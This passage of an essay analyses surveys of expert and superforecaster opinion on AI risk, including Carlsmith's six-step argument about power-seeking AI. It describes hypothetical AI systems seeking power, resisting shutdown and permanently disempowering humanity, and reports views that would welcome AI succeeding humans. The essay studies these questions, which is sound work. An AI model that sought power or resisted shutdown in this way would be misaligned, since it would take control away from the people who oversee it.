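How seriously to take the rapid column depends on how likely rapid progress is. The panel's best-known figure on that is a forecast of a vote share rather than a probability. The question asked what percentage of the panellists would say, at the end of 2030, that the world most closely matched the rapid scenario, and the average expert answered 23%. In November 2025, Murphy and colleagues reported this as a 23% chance that the rapid scenario would be the closest match.

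The share of votes a panellist expects rapid progress to receive can be very different from the chance she gives it of winning the vote. Suppose one panellist is sure that progress will be middling and that 23% of her colleagues will call it rapid anyway. She answers 23%, although she thinks rapid progress has almost no chance of winning. Another panellist thinks there is a 23% chance of progress so fast that everyone will call it rapid, and that otherwise nobody will. His expected vote share is also 23%, and that is his best answer because the institute scores answers by squared error.

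After readers pointed out the mistake, the institute corrected its wording to say that the average expert expected 23% of panellists to choose the rapid scenario, but it couldn't correct the answers. The scenario descriptions ran to several pages. At least one superforecaster admitted answering as if the question were about probability, and nobody knows how many others did the same.

The institute had good reason to ask about a vote, because people in 2030 may disagree about how fast progress has been, and forecasts can't be scored without an agreed result. Its 2026 question on artificial general intelligence is neater because it also relies on a vote but asks for a probability. It asks how likely it is that more than half of the panellists will agree that such AI exists before 2100. The median expert said 80%.

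Some evidence suggests that AI is progressing faster than the panel expects. In spring 2026 the median expert predicted that by the end of the year AI would complete software tasks that take a skilled person 3.4 hours, with 80% success. Before the survey closed, the evaluator METR had already measured a model at 3.1 hours. This is only one benchmark, but it is a reason to pay more attention to the rapid column than to the slow one.

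### Health, wealth and life satisfaction

In June and July 2026, the institute turned to the benefits of AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* reports the experts' median forecasts. If progress is rapid, they expect tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria to kill 500,000 people in 2050, compared with 1.65 million if it is slow. With rapid progress, they also expect American life expectancy to reach 95 by 2100 instead of 85, and advanced economies to be growing by 5% a year in 2050, more than double the recent rate.

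The experts don't expect people to feel much better about their lives. The world's average life rating was 5.44 out of 10 in 2025, and most median forecasts for 2040 are between 5.5 and 5.6, whether progress is slow or rapid. Some panellists thought the gains would be unevenly shared or that AI could cause a "crisis in human purpose". Most experts still expect AI to be good for the United States, so many of them are probably judging it by more than how satisfied people say they are. But the two questions cover different places and periods.

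These forecasts are consistent with a 10% chance of catastrophe by 2100 under the same rapid scenario. A median describes the middle of what someone expects, so a panellist can give a median forecast of 95 for life expectancy and still think there is a one in ten chance that AI kills a large part of humanity first.

### Putting one person's answers together

Because the same people answer month after month, the institute could in principle line up each panellist's views on size, direction and deaths. The match would be rough. The question about size runs to 2040, the one about direction covers only the United States until about 2046, and the one about deaths covers the whole world until 2030, 2050 or 2100. Even so, some combinations would be revealing:

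| Chance of level 10 | Chance of mass death | Overall impact | What the panellist might expect |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | Low | Positive | Prosperity under human control, or a peaceful takeover that they welcome |
| High | Low | Negative | A peaceful takeover that they regret, or human tyranny |
| High | High | Negative | A deadly takeover, or a war fought with AI |
| High | High | Positive | Replacement by AI that they welcome, or benefits that they think are worth the risk |

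Carla could appear in the first row or the last, depending on how many deaths she expected. Either row would also include people who expect humans to stay in charge, and the three answers would not distinguish her from them.

The institute's posts on these surveys report only group results, so they don't show how many panellists fall into each row. The explanations they summarise don't include anyone who expects AI to take over peacefully, whether or not they would welcome it. The group figures suggest that experts associate very large impacts mostly with futures in which few people die. Experts give level 10 an average probability of 11% by 2040, while the median expert gives an AI catastrophe a 2% chance by 2050. The gap is wide, although the comparison is loose because a few very worried experts could pull an average well above a median.

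None of the three questions covers who would be in control. In September 2026 the institute began asking about that separately, but it asked language models rather than the experts. Its new dashboard combines four leading models' forecasts of the probability of "AI-enabled human disempowerment" and the probability of mass death. The models' median forecasts for mass death are higher than the experts', at 6% by 2050 and 12.3% by 2100.

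## Carlsmith's argument and the superforecasters' view of its last step

In 2022 and 2023, superforecasters answered one question about whether AI would take power from humans and another about whether that would be a catastrophe. Both came from *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), a report by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, then at Open Philanthropy. The report splits the risk by 2070 into six steps. The fifth is that AI systems permanently disempower humanity, and the sixth is that this is an existential catastrophe. Carla, the indifferent respondent, could give an honest forecast at the fifth step and answer 0% at the sixth.

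### The six steps

The argument concerns AI systems with three properties. They beat the best humans at some tasks that bring real power, such as science, strategy or persuasion. They make and carry out plans in pursuit of objectives. They also understand fairly accurately what they could do with more power. By 2070, according to the argument:

1. It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems (65%).
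2. There are strong incentives to build and deploy them (80%).
3. Systems that won't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that will, but that still look attractive to deploy (40%).
4. Some deployed systems do seek power in unintended ways and cause, say, more than $1 trillion of damage in total (65%).
5. This power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity (40%).
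6. The disempowerment is an existential catastrophe (95%).

The percentages are Carlsmith's. Each assumes that all the earlier steps have happened, so the chance of all six is their product:

0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 5.1%

Carlsmith's central estimate moved between about 1% and 10% depending on his mood and what he had been thinking about. When he tried low and high values for every step, the estimate ranged from about 1% to 40%.

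The fifth step describes an AI takeover, since humans haven't agreed to be disempowered, and it is close to an event question. It doesn't require a single ruling machine. Carlsmith compares humanity to chimpanzees today, who have no power over their future even though no single human institution runs the world. It doesn't require violence either, because AI systems could gain much of their power by selling useful goods and services. Nearly all the moral judgment is in the sixth step. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023), which adapts Carlsmith's argument, also treats disempowerment and existential catastrophe as separate claims.

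### Why Carlsmith put 95% on the last step

Carlsmith writes that he hasn't thought about this step very much. He loosely follows Toby Ord and defines an existential catastrophe as an event that drastically reduces the value of the paths human civilization could realistically take. He thinks that if humanity lost power permanently and unintentionally, this would very likely be such a catastrophe.

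His main reason is that he doesn't expect AI systems to want the right things by default. He thinks some people are wrong to base their optimism on the hope that all sufficiently intelligent minds will converge on the same goals because those goals are objectively right. If someone programs an AI to lose at chess, he argues, making it more intelligent won't lead it to see that it ought to win, or to reduce poverty. He takes more seriously the idea that intelligent agents might learn to cooperate because cooperation benefits them, but thinks it unwise to rely on this when the AI systems are much more powerful than humans. He also mentions, but doesn't pursue, other grounds for optimism, such as the possibility that the AI systems would be conscious and have pleasant lives.

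Carlsmith thinks that sharing power with AI systems, especially conscious and cooperative ones, may eventually be the right path, and that some of them may have just claims to political rights. He objects to building systems that force this on humanity before anyone understands what is at stake, but he doesn't claim that humans have a deep right to rule. Under his definition, whether the outcome is a catastrophe depends on how valuable the future would be, so a lack of consent doesn't by itself make it one.

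He also invites readers to substitute their own definition of existential catastrophe, which makes pooled answers harder to interpret. Readers who all use Ord's definition could still answer differently, depending on what they mean by humanity's potential. If it is the best future still open to humanity, a takeover might destroy very little, because the AI systems could in principle choose to create that future. If it is the value a reasonable person would expect the future to have, the same takeover might destroy nearly all of it.

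### Where the two estimates part

Open Philanthropy paid for the superforecasters' review. Open Philanthropy describes a $231,000 contract with Good Judgment, a forecasting company. Twenty-one superforecasters first answered alone in September 2022. They then discussed the questions on a shared platform, where other superforecasters joined them, and everyone could update their answers in May 2023. Carlsmith (2023), in *Superforecasting the premises in "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, gives the final medians:

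| Step | Carlsmith | Superforecasters | Carlsmith's figure divided by theirs | Share of the gap (log scale) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Systems feasible | 65% | 80% | 0.8 | −6% |
| Strong incentives | 80% | 90% | 0.9 | −4% |
| Alignment much harder | 40% | 58% | 0.7 | −12% |
| Over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 25% | 2.6 | 30% |
| Permanent disempowerment | 40% | 5% | 8 | 65% |
| Existential catastrophe | 95% | 40% | 2.4 | 27% |
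| Product | 5.1% | 0.2% | 25 | 100% |

The superforecasters were more worried than Carlsmith about the first three steps. They thought powerful AI systems were more likely to arrive and safe ones were harder to build, which alone would have doubled his estimate. But they were much less worried about the later steps. The probabilities for the first five steps multiply to 5.4% for Carlsmith and 0.5% for the superforecasters, a tenfold difference, and including the last step makes it 25-fold.

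Since the steps multiply, logarithms are the natural way to divide up the gap. The last step's share is

ln(95/40) / ln(5.14/0.209) = 0.87/3.20 ≈ 27%

In percentage points, the share of the gap due to the last step would depend on whose estimate is changed. If Carlsmith adopted the superforecasters' 40% for that step, his estimate would fall from 5.1% to 2.2%, which closes 60% of the gap. If the superforecasters adopted his 95%, their estimate would rise from 0.2% to 0.5%, which closes 6%. On a logarithmic scale, the share is the same either way.

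So disagreement about whether a takeover would be a catastrophe accounts for roughly a quarter of the gap. Most of the rest comes from disagreement about whether AI systems that had already done enormous damage would go on to disempower everyone.

### How far to trust the quarter

Multiplying the median probabilities for each step can give a different result from taking the median of the forecasters' own products. Suppose three forecasters answer two steps with 90% and 10%, 10% and 90%, and 50% and 50%. The median for each step is 50%, so multiplying the medians gives 25%. But the forecasters' own products are 9%, 9% and 25%, with a median of 9%.

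Multiplying the superforecasters' median answers for the individual steps gives a different result from the median of their overall answers. The product was higher in the first round (about 0.9%, against 0.3%) and lower in May 2023 (0.2%, against 1%). Carlsmith's 5% is therefore 25 times the May 2023 product and five times the May 2023 overall median. If the last step also contributed a factor of 2.4 to the fivefold gap, it would account for about half of it. Nobody can check this from the medians, because the 1% isn't broken down by step.

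The first round also gave a much higher median for the last step, 76.5%. With first-round medians for every step, the last step accounts for only about an eighth of the gap. Its share is about a quarter with the final medians, but slightly different inputs would give half or an eighth.

The comparison also uses an outdated estimate from Carlsmith, who raised his overall figure to more than 10% in May 2022, before the superforecasters answered. A change to the last step can't explain the rise, because moving it from 95% to 100% would have raised his overall figure to only 5.4%. If he still put the last step at 95%, his new figure was at least 48 times the superforecasters' product, and the last step accounted for at most 22% of that gap. AI has since advanced so quickly that the first step now looks much more likely than either side thought, but even putting that step at 100% would raise the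 superforecasters' product by only a quarter.

They also gave a 6% chance that, if artificial general intelligence exists by 2070, losing control of it would cause human extinction or drastically curtail humanity's potential by 2200. They gave a 40% chance of such AI by 2070, which implies an overall risk of about 2.4%. The extra 130 years could explain why this is higher than 1%. This question also mixes how likely a takeover is with how bad it would be, so it doesn't help separate the two.

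### Whether many steps push the estimate down

The superforecasters' overall estimate was five times the product of their median estimates for the individual steps. Critics of multi-step arguments would expect a gap like this, because they think multiplying the probabilities of many steps gives too low a result. Eliezer Yudkowsky calls this error the "multiple stage fallacy", and Carlsmith describes three ways it could happen.

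People may fail to imagine that the earlier steps have happened. At the fifth step, a forecaster should picture a world in which AI systems have already defeated many safeguards and done more than $1 trillion of damage, about as much as six Hurricane Katrinas. Someone still picturing today's world will probably be too optimistic about what happens next.

People may also be reluctant to give very high probabilities. If each of six steps has a true probability of 95%, the chance of all six is about 74%. A cautious forecaster who gives each step 80% will get about 26%, and adding more steps would lower the result further.

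Finally, the conclusion can be true even if one of the steps is false. For example, a company might deploy a dangerous system out of curiosity, without any strong incentive. Carlsmith accepts this point and treats the product of his probabilities as a lower bound, to which he would add a percentage point or two. The forecaster Eli Lifland, who reviewed the report, thought the argument's structure encouraged optimism because it lists what must go wrong rather than what must go right. He put the risk at 30%.

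A single question can also lead to the opposite mistake, by hiding that an outcome needs many things to happen. Carlsmith tested himself with a three-step version and got 65% × 35% × 20%, again about 5%. This is only weak evidence that his estimate was free of bias, because he had tried to keep his answers consistent and was used to thinking in six steps. Nate Soares of MIRI also compressed the argument into three steps and got more than 77%. He expected AI to arrive sooner and society to respond badly, so the number of steps can't account for much of his disagreement with Carlsmith.

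The survey asked the superforecasters whether multiplying their probabilities for the steps gave a different result from their overall judgment. In the first round, about half gave an overall probability close to that product. They may have judged the two to be consistent, or they may have just multiplied, in which case their overall answers can't be used to check the method.

A reluctance to give high probabilities might lower an answer on the last step from 98% to 85%, but it can hardly explain answers of 5% or 10%. Shortening the argument also has a drawback, because Carlsmith's short version and Soares's both put disempowerment and catastrophe in the same step, which makes that step a mixed question.

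### What a low answer to the last step can mean

The superforecasters were divided over the last step in the first-round answers that Carlsmith published. Nine of the 21 answered 95% or more, eight answered 20% or less, and the other four gave answers from 50% to below 95%. The final median of 40% suggests a mildly sceptical group, but it falls in a range that nobody had chosen in the first round. The superforecasters who were also AI experts had a median of 20%, compared with 95% for the others.

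Some of the change from 76.5% to 40% may come from people who joined later, so it doesn't show that the original 21 talked each other into a lower number. The percentages also don't show why anyone answered low. There are at least four possibilities:

| What the forecaster thinks or does | Type of claim | Belongs in the last step? |
|---|---|---|
| AI systems would create a good future | A prediction about AI and a judgment about what is good | Yes |
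| Humans would live well without power | A prediction about their lives and a judgment that comfort is enough | Yes |
| Humans would regain power | A prediction | No, because the fifth step says "permanently" |
| Reports the overall chance of catastrophe | A misreading | No |

The philosopher David Thorstad, another of the reviewers, doubted that disempowerment would be permanent. He correctly applied that doubt to the fifth step, giving it 0.5%, and gave the sixth step 98%. A forecaster who had the same doubt but applied it to the sixth step would look like someone who doesn't mind AI rule.

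Some people seem to have misread the question. One superforecaster's answers to the first five steps imply a 0.1% chance of permanent disempowerment by 2070, but they gave a 5% chance of existential catastrophe. The catastrophe requires the disempowerment, so it can't be more likely. This forecaster answered 6% on the last step, which looks more like an overall risk than a conditional one. Another put the last step at 10% and the overall risk at 15%, although the first five steps multiplied to only 4%. Both might instead have distrusted the multiplication or counted other routes to catastrophe. Leaving out these two people would raise the first-round median for the last step from 76.5% to 86.5%. It would raise the AI experts' median from 20% to only 35%, so misreading by these two doesn't explain most of the difference between the groups.

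### The other reviewers

Before the superforecasters, Open Philanthropy had asked philosophers, AI researchers and forecasters to review a draft. In *Reviews of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* (Carlsmith, 2021), Carlsmith collected the reviews he was allowed to publish. Ten reviewers answered the last step separately:

| Reviewer | Disempowerment, given the earlier steps | Catastrophe, given disempowerment | Overall risk by 2070 |
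|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo | 95% | 98% | 65% |
| Neel Nanda | 64% | 98% | 9% |
| David Thorstad | 0.5% | 98% | 0.00002% |
| Eli Lifland | 80% | 95% | 30% |
| Ben Levinstein | 50% | 90% | 12% |
| Christian Tarsney | 50% | 80% | 3.5% |
| Ben Garfinkel | 30% | 75% | 0.4% |
| Anonymous software engineer | 90% | 70% | 2% |
| Leopold Aschenbrenner | 20% | 50% | 0.5% |
| Anonymous computer scientist | Far below 1% | Far below 0.1% | Below 0.001% |

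Kokotajlo and Thorstad gave the same answer to the last step, though their overall estimates differ by a factor of more than three million. Nobody answered below 50% except the computer scientist, who Carlsmith suspected had misread the question. The last step therefore at most halved each of the other nine estimates, while the earlier steps moved them by orders of magnitude.

Tarsney thought that in some of these scenarios humans ought to have given the AI systems power but hadn't. This value judgment lowered his answer by only 20 points. Aschenbrenner (2021), in *Alignment report reviewer questions*, gives two reasons of different kinds for going down to 50%.

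His first reason is mostly a prediction. He thought humans would fight hard against AI systems with terrible goals and would probably win. Any AI systems that did take control would therefore likely have goals that were only slightly off, because people wouldn't have tried very hard to stop them. He imagines an AI that maximises economic output, which mostly benefits people but leaves too little room for opera. He compares such a takeover to a victory for a political party one dislikes. A value judgment also supports this argument, since he thinks present-day society isn't especially well aligned with human interests either and that the AI might do better.

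Carlsmith replied that, in most cases where the first five steps are true, people would have wanted to stop the takeover and been unable to. He also doubted that a slightly wrong goal would produce only a slightly worse world. Output and welfare go together today, but a powerful system that pursued output to the extreme could break that connection. He granted that someone pessimistic enough about human civilization would see less at stake.

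Aschenbrenner's second reason is that AI systems might have better values than humans. He argues that evolution is a crude process, yet it produced creatures with a sophisticated morality, so training might do the same for AI. He also argues that a smarter system should be more likely to know what is right. Carlsmith doubted that a system trained to maximise clicks on a website would end up with anything like human morality. The two also disagree about the nature of morality, since Carlsmith thinks the right values for humans to pursue depend closely on what humans happen to care about.

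### Whether forecasting skill matters here

Carlsmith became somewhat more sceptical of his own view but didn't move far towards the superforecasters. Their written arguments hadn't persuaded him much, and he was unsure how far to trust superforecasters on long-range questions. In a footnote, he adds that he is less inclined to defer to them on the last step in particular, because it seems to him "substantially a matter of philosophy/ethics rather than empirical forecasting".

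Carlsmith is right that a good record of predicting elections is little evidence that someone can judge whether comfort makes up for lost power. But his exchange with Aschenbrenner was largely about facts, such as which AI systems could take over and what they would do afterwards, and his own 95% depends on a prediction that AI systems won't converge on good values. Suppose one forecaster thinks 40% of takeovers would be hostile, and is certain that hostile AI rule would be a catastrophe and kind AI rule wouldn't. Another is sure what AI rule would look like but only 40% confident that it would count as a catastrophe. Both answer 40%, but forecasting skill is relevant to the first answer and hardly at all to the second.

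Superforecasters' skill may not carry over well even to the predictive part of this step. They earned their reputation on questions that were resolved within months or a few years, and nobody has practice predicting how AI systems would govern. Philosophers might be better judges of the purely moral part. The three in the table, Levinstein, Tarsney and Thorstad, answered 90%, 80% and 98%, all much closer to Carlsmith's answer than to the superforecasters' 40%. But three people chosen by Open Philanthropy can't represent a discipline in which some doubt that extinction itself would be bad.

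Readers can use the superforecasters' earlier answers without deciding whose judgment to trust on the last step. The first five medians imply about a 0.5% chance that AI permanently disempowers humanity by 2070. If the superforecasters reached their overall 1% by multiplying by their 40% for the last step, the implied chance is 2.5%. Someone who thinks any such future would be a catastrophe can use these figures as they are, and Carla can multiply them by zero. Surveys with a separate scale for how bad an outcome would be also let readers substitute their own judgment, without the four earlier steps.

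## Respondents who would accept being replaced by AI

Some well-known people in AI have publicly taken a position similar to that of the fictional Carla. Jacobin's *Can Humanity Survive AI?* (2024) reports that in July 2023 Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, said AI might push humans out of existence and argued that "we should not resist succession". Eight years earlier, he had asked an audience to suppose that AI kills everyone, and then asked whether it was "so bad" for humans not to be the final form of intelligent life. He told the magazine's reporter that biological extinction is "not the point", because human understanding and consciousness "can go on without meat humans".

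According to the same article, Google co-founder Larry Page has reportedly called efforts to prevent extinction by AI "speciesist". This is a second-hand account, unlike Sutton's remarks, which are in his own words. Neither man gave a probability, but Sutton's remarks suggest how a respondent could read AI Impacts' phrase "on humanity" to include machines.

### Any successor, or only a worthy one

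Some people would accept any AI more capable than humans as a successor, while others would accept only one that is conscious or has moral worth. Suppose two respondents both think there is a 20% chance that AI replaces humans, and an even chance that such an AI would be conscious. The respondent who would accept any capable successor answers 0% to a question about extremely bad outcomes, while the one who would accept only a conscious successor answers 10%. Because 10% looks like an ordinary forecast, counting the zeros in a survey would not identify everyone who would accept some form of replacement.

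In an online discussion of P(doom), one commenter defined doom as a future in which "the universe gets populated by AI with no moral worth", such as machines that only make paperclips. Under that definition, an AI with moral worth could kill every human without causing doom. But the commenter also listed three things they cared about: their own survival, the survival of people they know, and a distant future full of beings who descend from humanity in some way and share values such as love and curiosity. An AI that killed everyone would rule out the first two, even if it had moral worth. The commenter would presumably hate that outcome, though their P(doom) leaves it out, so a respondent who gives a low number under a narrow definition may still care whether AI kills everyone.

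### How many there may be

In September 2025, people who want AI to succeed humanity met at the New York Academy of Sciences for an invitation-only symposium on creating a "Worthy Successor". Vox's *The people who want AI to replace humanity* (2026) calls them a subculture of growing importance. When one speaker suggested that AI could remain just a tool, the organiser, Dan Faggella, told him he was in "probably the only room in the country where most people disagree with you". So even Faggella seems to think that few people share the symposium's view.

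Landymore's *Apocalypse Now, Hopefully* describes a Wall Street Journal essay in which David A. Price calls AI leaders and researchers who would accept being replaced by AI "cheerful apocalyptics". The label and a symposium show that the view exists, but not how common it is among the researchers who answer surveys.

The closest thing to a count comes from the AI researcher Andrew Critch (2024), in *My motivation and theory of change for working in AI healthtech*. He wrote that he had met a surprising number of people who seemed to feel "okay with causing human extinction in the service of other goals". Based on talking to hundreds of colleagues, he estimated that "more than 1% of AI developers feel this way", and "maybe as high as 10%". He said many of those colleagues had told him that humanity probably doesn't deserve to survive and that AI should replace it.

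This is very weak evidence. Critch didn't choose his colleagues at random, ask them all the same question or report how many gave each answer, and the top of his range is ten times the bottom. Striking remarks about human extinction are easier to remember than routine technical ones, and some colleagues may have been joking or arguing for the sake of it. Critch also isn't a neutral observer, though that doesn't make his count wrong. He gives a 50% chance that humanity will gradually cede control to AI and die out as a result, and he expects people who accept replacement to help drive this.

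His estimate also includes people who might answer a survey just as Ada would. He lists several attitudes that can lead someone to accept extinction:

- Some people care more about their own goals, or their group's, than about humanity.
- Some are too fixed on a short-term aim to think about what follows.
- Some think humanity is harmful and deserves to go.
- Some would sacrifice humanity for a transhumanist future, or for an AI they love.
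- Some see AI systems as humanity's children.

Critch compares the first attitude to that of tobacco companies that get rich by making people sick. A tobacco executive can know that cancer is bad for customers, and a selfish or short-sighted AI developer could likewise accept a risk of extinction and still call extinction extremely bad. Only people who think the outcome itself is acceptable have a reason to leave it out of their answer, and they may be considerably fewer than Critch's 1% to 10%.

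No published survey of AI researchers appears to include a direct question about whether it would be acceptable for AI to replace humans. Until one does, we can only calculate how much different numbers of indifferent respondents would affect a survey's results.

### How far they could move the results

Suppose a share s of respondents answer zero purely because they are indifferent. Their answers sit at the bottom of the distribution, so without them the median would move to what is now percentile

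(1 + s) / 2

If 10 people out of 100 answer zero for this reason, removing them leaves 90, and their median is at the 55th percentile of the original group. AI Impacts used the same method in reverse when it checked that missing answers couldn't have changed its medians.

If the mean of all the answers is m and the share of indifferent respondents is s, the mean without them is m / (1 − s). With s at 10%, a mean of 14.4% becomes 16%.

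The effect on the median depends on how many people gave each answer. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, 47% of those asked about extinction or disempowerment from AI advances, with no deadline, answered 10% or more. The answers of 10% therefore begin at about the 53rd percentile, and moving to the 55th would double the median from 5% to 10%. More generally, if h is the share who answered at least 10%, the median reaches 10% when s is at least 1 − 2h:

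| 2023 question | Median | Answered at least 10% | Indifferent share that would make the median 10% | Mean | Mean without an indifferent 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Extremely bad" outcome | 5% | 38% | 24% | 9% | 10% |
| Extinction or disempowerment from AI advances within 100 years | 5% | 41% | 18% | 14.4% | 16% |
| The same, with no deadline | 5% | 47% | 6% | 16.2% | 18% |
| The same, from inability to control AI | 10% | 51% | Already 10% | 19.4% | 21.6% |

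At 1%, the bottom of Critch's range, none of the three medians of 5% would change, and no mean would rise by more than about 0.2 points. At 10%, the top, one of the medians would double, and every mean would rise by a ninth. The doubling is another effect of respondents giving round numbers. Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI Impacts Survey December 2023 Edition* suggests that the "real" median is about 8%, which is sensible because a few respondents can move the reported figure from 5% to 10%. The change in the means is a better measure of the size of the distortion.

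These figures overstate the effect of a given number of indifferent people in one respect, because they are calculated as if all of those people answer zero. An indifferent respondent who reads the extinction questions carefully should report how likely they think the outcome is.

But the calculation can also understate the effect, because it assumes that the indifferent respondents would otherwise have answered like everyone else. People who accept being replaced may think it more likely than most researchers do. In the extreme case, 10% of respondents are certain that AI will disempower humanity but answer zero because they don't mind. Their true forecasts would raise the mean from 14.4% to 24.4%, rather than to 16%. It would also take fewer indifferent respondents to raise the median to 10%. If they all privately put the chance at 10% or more, shares of 12%, 9% and 3% would be enough in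 the first three rows.

So 16% is an upper bound for s = 10% only if the indifferent respondents make the same forecasts as the rest. Without that assumption, the upper bound is 24.4%, but the true figure would be that high only if every indifferent researcher were certain of being replaced and also ignored the wording of the question, which is hard to believe.

The number of zeros also limits how much indifferent respondents could have lowered the mean. On the version with no deadline, the 25th and 75th percentiles were 19 points apart. Since people tend to give round numbers, these were almost certainly 1% and 20%, which means fewer than a quarter of respondents answered zero. Even if every zero came from an indifferent respondent, excluding them would raise the mean from 16.2% to less than 21.6%.

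The same arithmetic helps with the 2023 results, where the mean probability was oddly lower for "extremely bad" outcomes (9%) than for extinction or disempowerment (16.2%). A commenter on Mowshowitz's post suggested that the answers made sense if some people think severe disempowerment is good, but partly withdrew the idea after realising they had misread which questions he was comparing. If indifferent respondents made up 10% of the sample, they would have to give extinction or disempowerment an average probability of 72% to explain the whole 7.2-point gap. If they made up only 1%, they could explain at most one point. Critch wasn't counting people like Ben, who would mind dying but not losing power. There may be many more of them, so they could explain more of the gap.

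Respondents who would accept being replaced by AI could much more easily have lowered the results of Bensinger's 2021 survey, because its questions didn't name an event. The mean answer was about 40% for the question about AI systems not doing what people intended. If 10% of the sample answered zero because they were indifferent to being replaced, excluding them would raise that mean to about 44%. But Bensinger surveyed people working on long-term AI risk, who are probably less likely than most AI researchers to welcome a takeover.

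### Other reasons for a low answer

Many AI researchers have doubted that powerful AI would come soon. In *Facing AI extinction*, Krueger (2023) asks why so many of his fellow researchers dismiss the risk, and admits that before 2012 he didn't expect human-level AI in his lifetime. This doubt is a good reason to give a low probability of disaster by some date, but a poor one when the question has no deadline. It is irrelevant to AI Impacts' five-category question, which tells respondents to assume that such AI will exist. Some respondents probably answer from a general sense that the subject is remote, whatever they are told to assume.

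Others accept that powerful AI is coming but doubt that it would turn against people. AI Impacts showed respondents a version of the computer scientist Stuart Russell's argument that a capable system with a badly specified goal could ruin things people care about, and would try to preserve itself and gain resources. Of the 1,322 who answered, 5% called this "not a real problem" and 9% called it "not an important problem". Their combined share exceeds the top of Critch's range. Milder doubts are more common. The same survey asked about eleven traits that some AI systems might have by 2043, and acting to gain power was the only one that the median respondent thought less likely than not.

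University College London asked researchers an open question about their greatest worries, and some of the answers, published by RAI UK, express doubts of this kind. One respondent worried about how people deploy much more "stupid" AI for their own benefit, rather than about a superintelligent AI going rogue. Misuse was the greatest worry for 9.9% of respondents and misinformation for 8.8%. A respondent could give any of these answers without being indifferent to human extinction.

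Some researchers may never have considered that their work could cause extinction. In the discussion of the forum post *Four mindset disagreements behind existential risk*, one participant compares AI risk with early advice on masks during the COVID-19 pandemic. Officials knew that masks might help but wanted more evidence before recommending them. The participant argues that for many machine learning researchers, literal extinction "just isn't in the outcome space", so unlike the officials, they aren't waiting for evidence about it. Someone in that position might answer zero without making a forecast or a value judgment.

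Rounding matters least, because a respondent who thinks the chance is 0.3% and writes 0% is off by less than half a percentage point. AI Impacts points out that such cases don't change the median and barely change the mean. But an indifferent respondent who writes 0% could have a forecast of any size, even 90%.

### Field's survey on familiarity with the arguments

The remaining explanation is that people give low answers because they don't know the arguments. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, tested this by emailing about 1,090 people. Most had published at the machine learning conference NeurIPS, and the rest included PhD students and safety researchers from a Cambridge fellowship. Of the 111 who took part, about two thirds were academics, 16% worked in industry and 9% were safety researchers. They rated their familiarity with various concepts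 and their agreement with nine statements, including these:

| Statement | Agreed |
|---|---|
| Human-level AI is too far away to worry about | 42% |
| People generally overstate catastrophic risks from AI | 43% |
| Future AIs will be tools without goals of their own | 37% |
| We can always turn AIs off if they behave badly | 35% |
| Sufficiently advanced AIs will develop drives for self-preservation and control | 51% |
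| Some AIs, now or in future, may have welfare we should care about | 57% |
| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% |

In the first statement, Field uses "AGI" as shorthand for human-level AI, meaning AI that is better at science and engineering research than the best human scientists. AI has advanced a lot since the survey, so fewer people would probably call AGI too far away today.

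Many respondents knew little about AI safety. "Instrumental convergence" is the idea that AI systems with very different goals would pursue some of the same means, such as staying switched on. Of the whole sample, 63% had never heard of it or had only heard the name, and 21% knew it well or fairly well. The abstract wrongly gives 21% as the share who had heard of it at all.

Respondents who knew more about AI safety also tended to worry more. Only 15% of those familiar with "scalable oversight" (supervising AI systems more capable than the supervisors) agreed that we can always turn AIs off, compared with 41% of the rest. Familiarity with instrumental convergence correlated negatively (−0.23) with the view that people overstate catastrophic risks.

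Field suggests that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity than from disagreement with the arguments, but the data support a weaker conclusion. Familiarity accounts for only about 5% of the variation in answers (the correlation is −0.23, and 0.23² ≈ 0.05). The causation could also run the other way, since people who are already worried have more reason to read about AI safety. Field tried to test the effect of reading by giving each participant one of four passages, three of which discussed the dangers of advanced technology and one of which avoided existential risk. Their answers barely changed. But a short passage is a weak substitute for knowing a field. Also, only 87 people reached the last part of the survey, or about 22 per passage, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect.

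The response rate was about 10%, and Field acknowledges that people already interested in AI safety may have been more likely to reply. If so, familiarity among AI researchers is even lower than the survey found.

Field's survey didn't ask whether it would be acceptable for AI to replace humans, but it did ask about AI welfare. Respondents who agreed that AIs may have welfare were less likely to say that people overstate catastrophic risks (a correlation of −0.24) and more likely to expect self-preservation drives (0.33). They were no keener on building human-level AI quickly. The first correlation would be expected to be positive if many low answers came from people who welcome AI as a worthy successor, since they would probably agree that AIs can have welfare that matters and will develop drives of their own, and might also say that people overstate the catastrophic risks. Field writes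 that the belief in AI welfare has little correlation with other beliefs, but these two correlations are at least as large as the one between familiarity and scepticism about risk.

Part of this pattern comes from the safety researchers, who agreed most strongly that AIs may have welfare and disagreed most strongly that people overstate the risks. In general, though, respondents who thought people overstate the risks also tended to see AI as a tool that its users can turn off. A tool with no goals would be a poor successor, so these respondents probably gave low answers because they don't believe in the danger.

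The sample is too small to rule out a minority who think differently. If 5% of the 87 people who reached the end were indifferent, that would be about four people, too few to affect a correlation much. People who would accept any capable successor, whether or not it had welfare, wouldn't show up in this pattern at all.

### Telling indifference from disbelief

Disbelief is the most likely explanation for a zero from someone who has never heard the arguments for worrying about AI and sees it as a tool, and the least likely for a zero from someone who knows those arguments, expects powerful AI soon and thinks it will have its own goals. Surveys that collect all these answers from the same people, as Field's did, could report how many respondents fit each description instead of only correlations.

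The two kinds of respondent should also react differently to new evidence. If AI systems started seizing resources and resisting shutdown, people who had doubted the mechanism should raise their estimates, while Carla's answer to a question about "extremely bad" outcomes would stay at zero. Telling people to assume that a takeover has happened can separate the two groups in a similar way without waiting for such evidence, because it removes every doubt about timing and mechanism. Carlsmith's last step did this, and the superforecasters' median was 40%, so many of them still had some reason not to call it a catastrophe. They could have predicted that AI would treat people well, so even this step doesn't isolate indifference.

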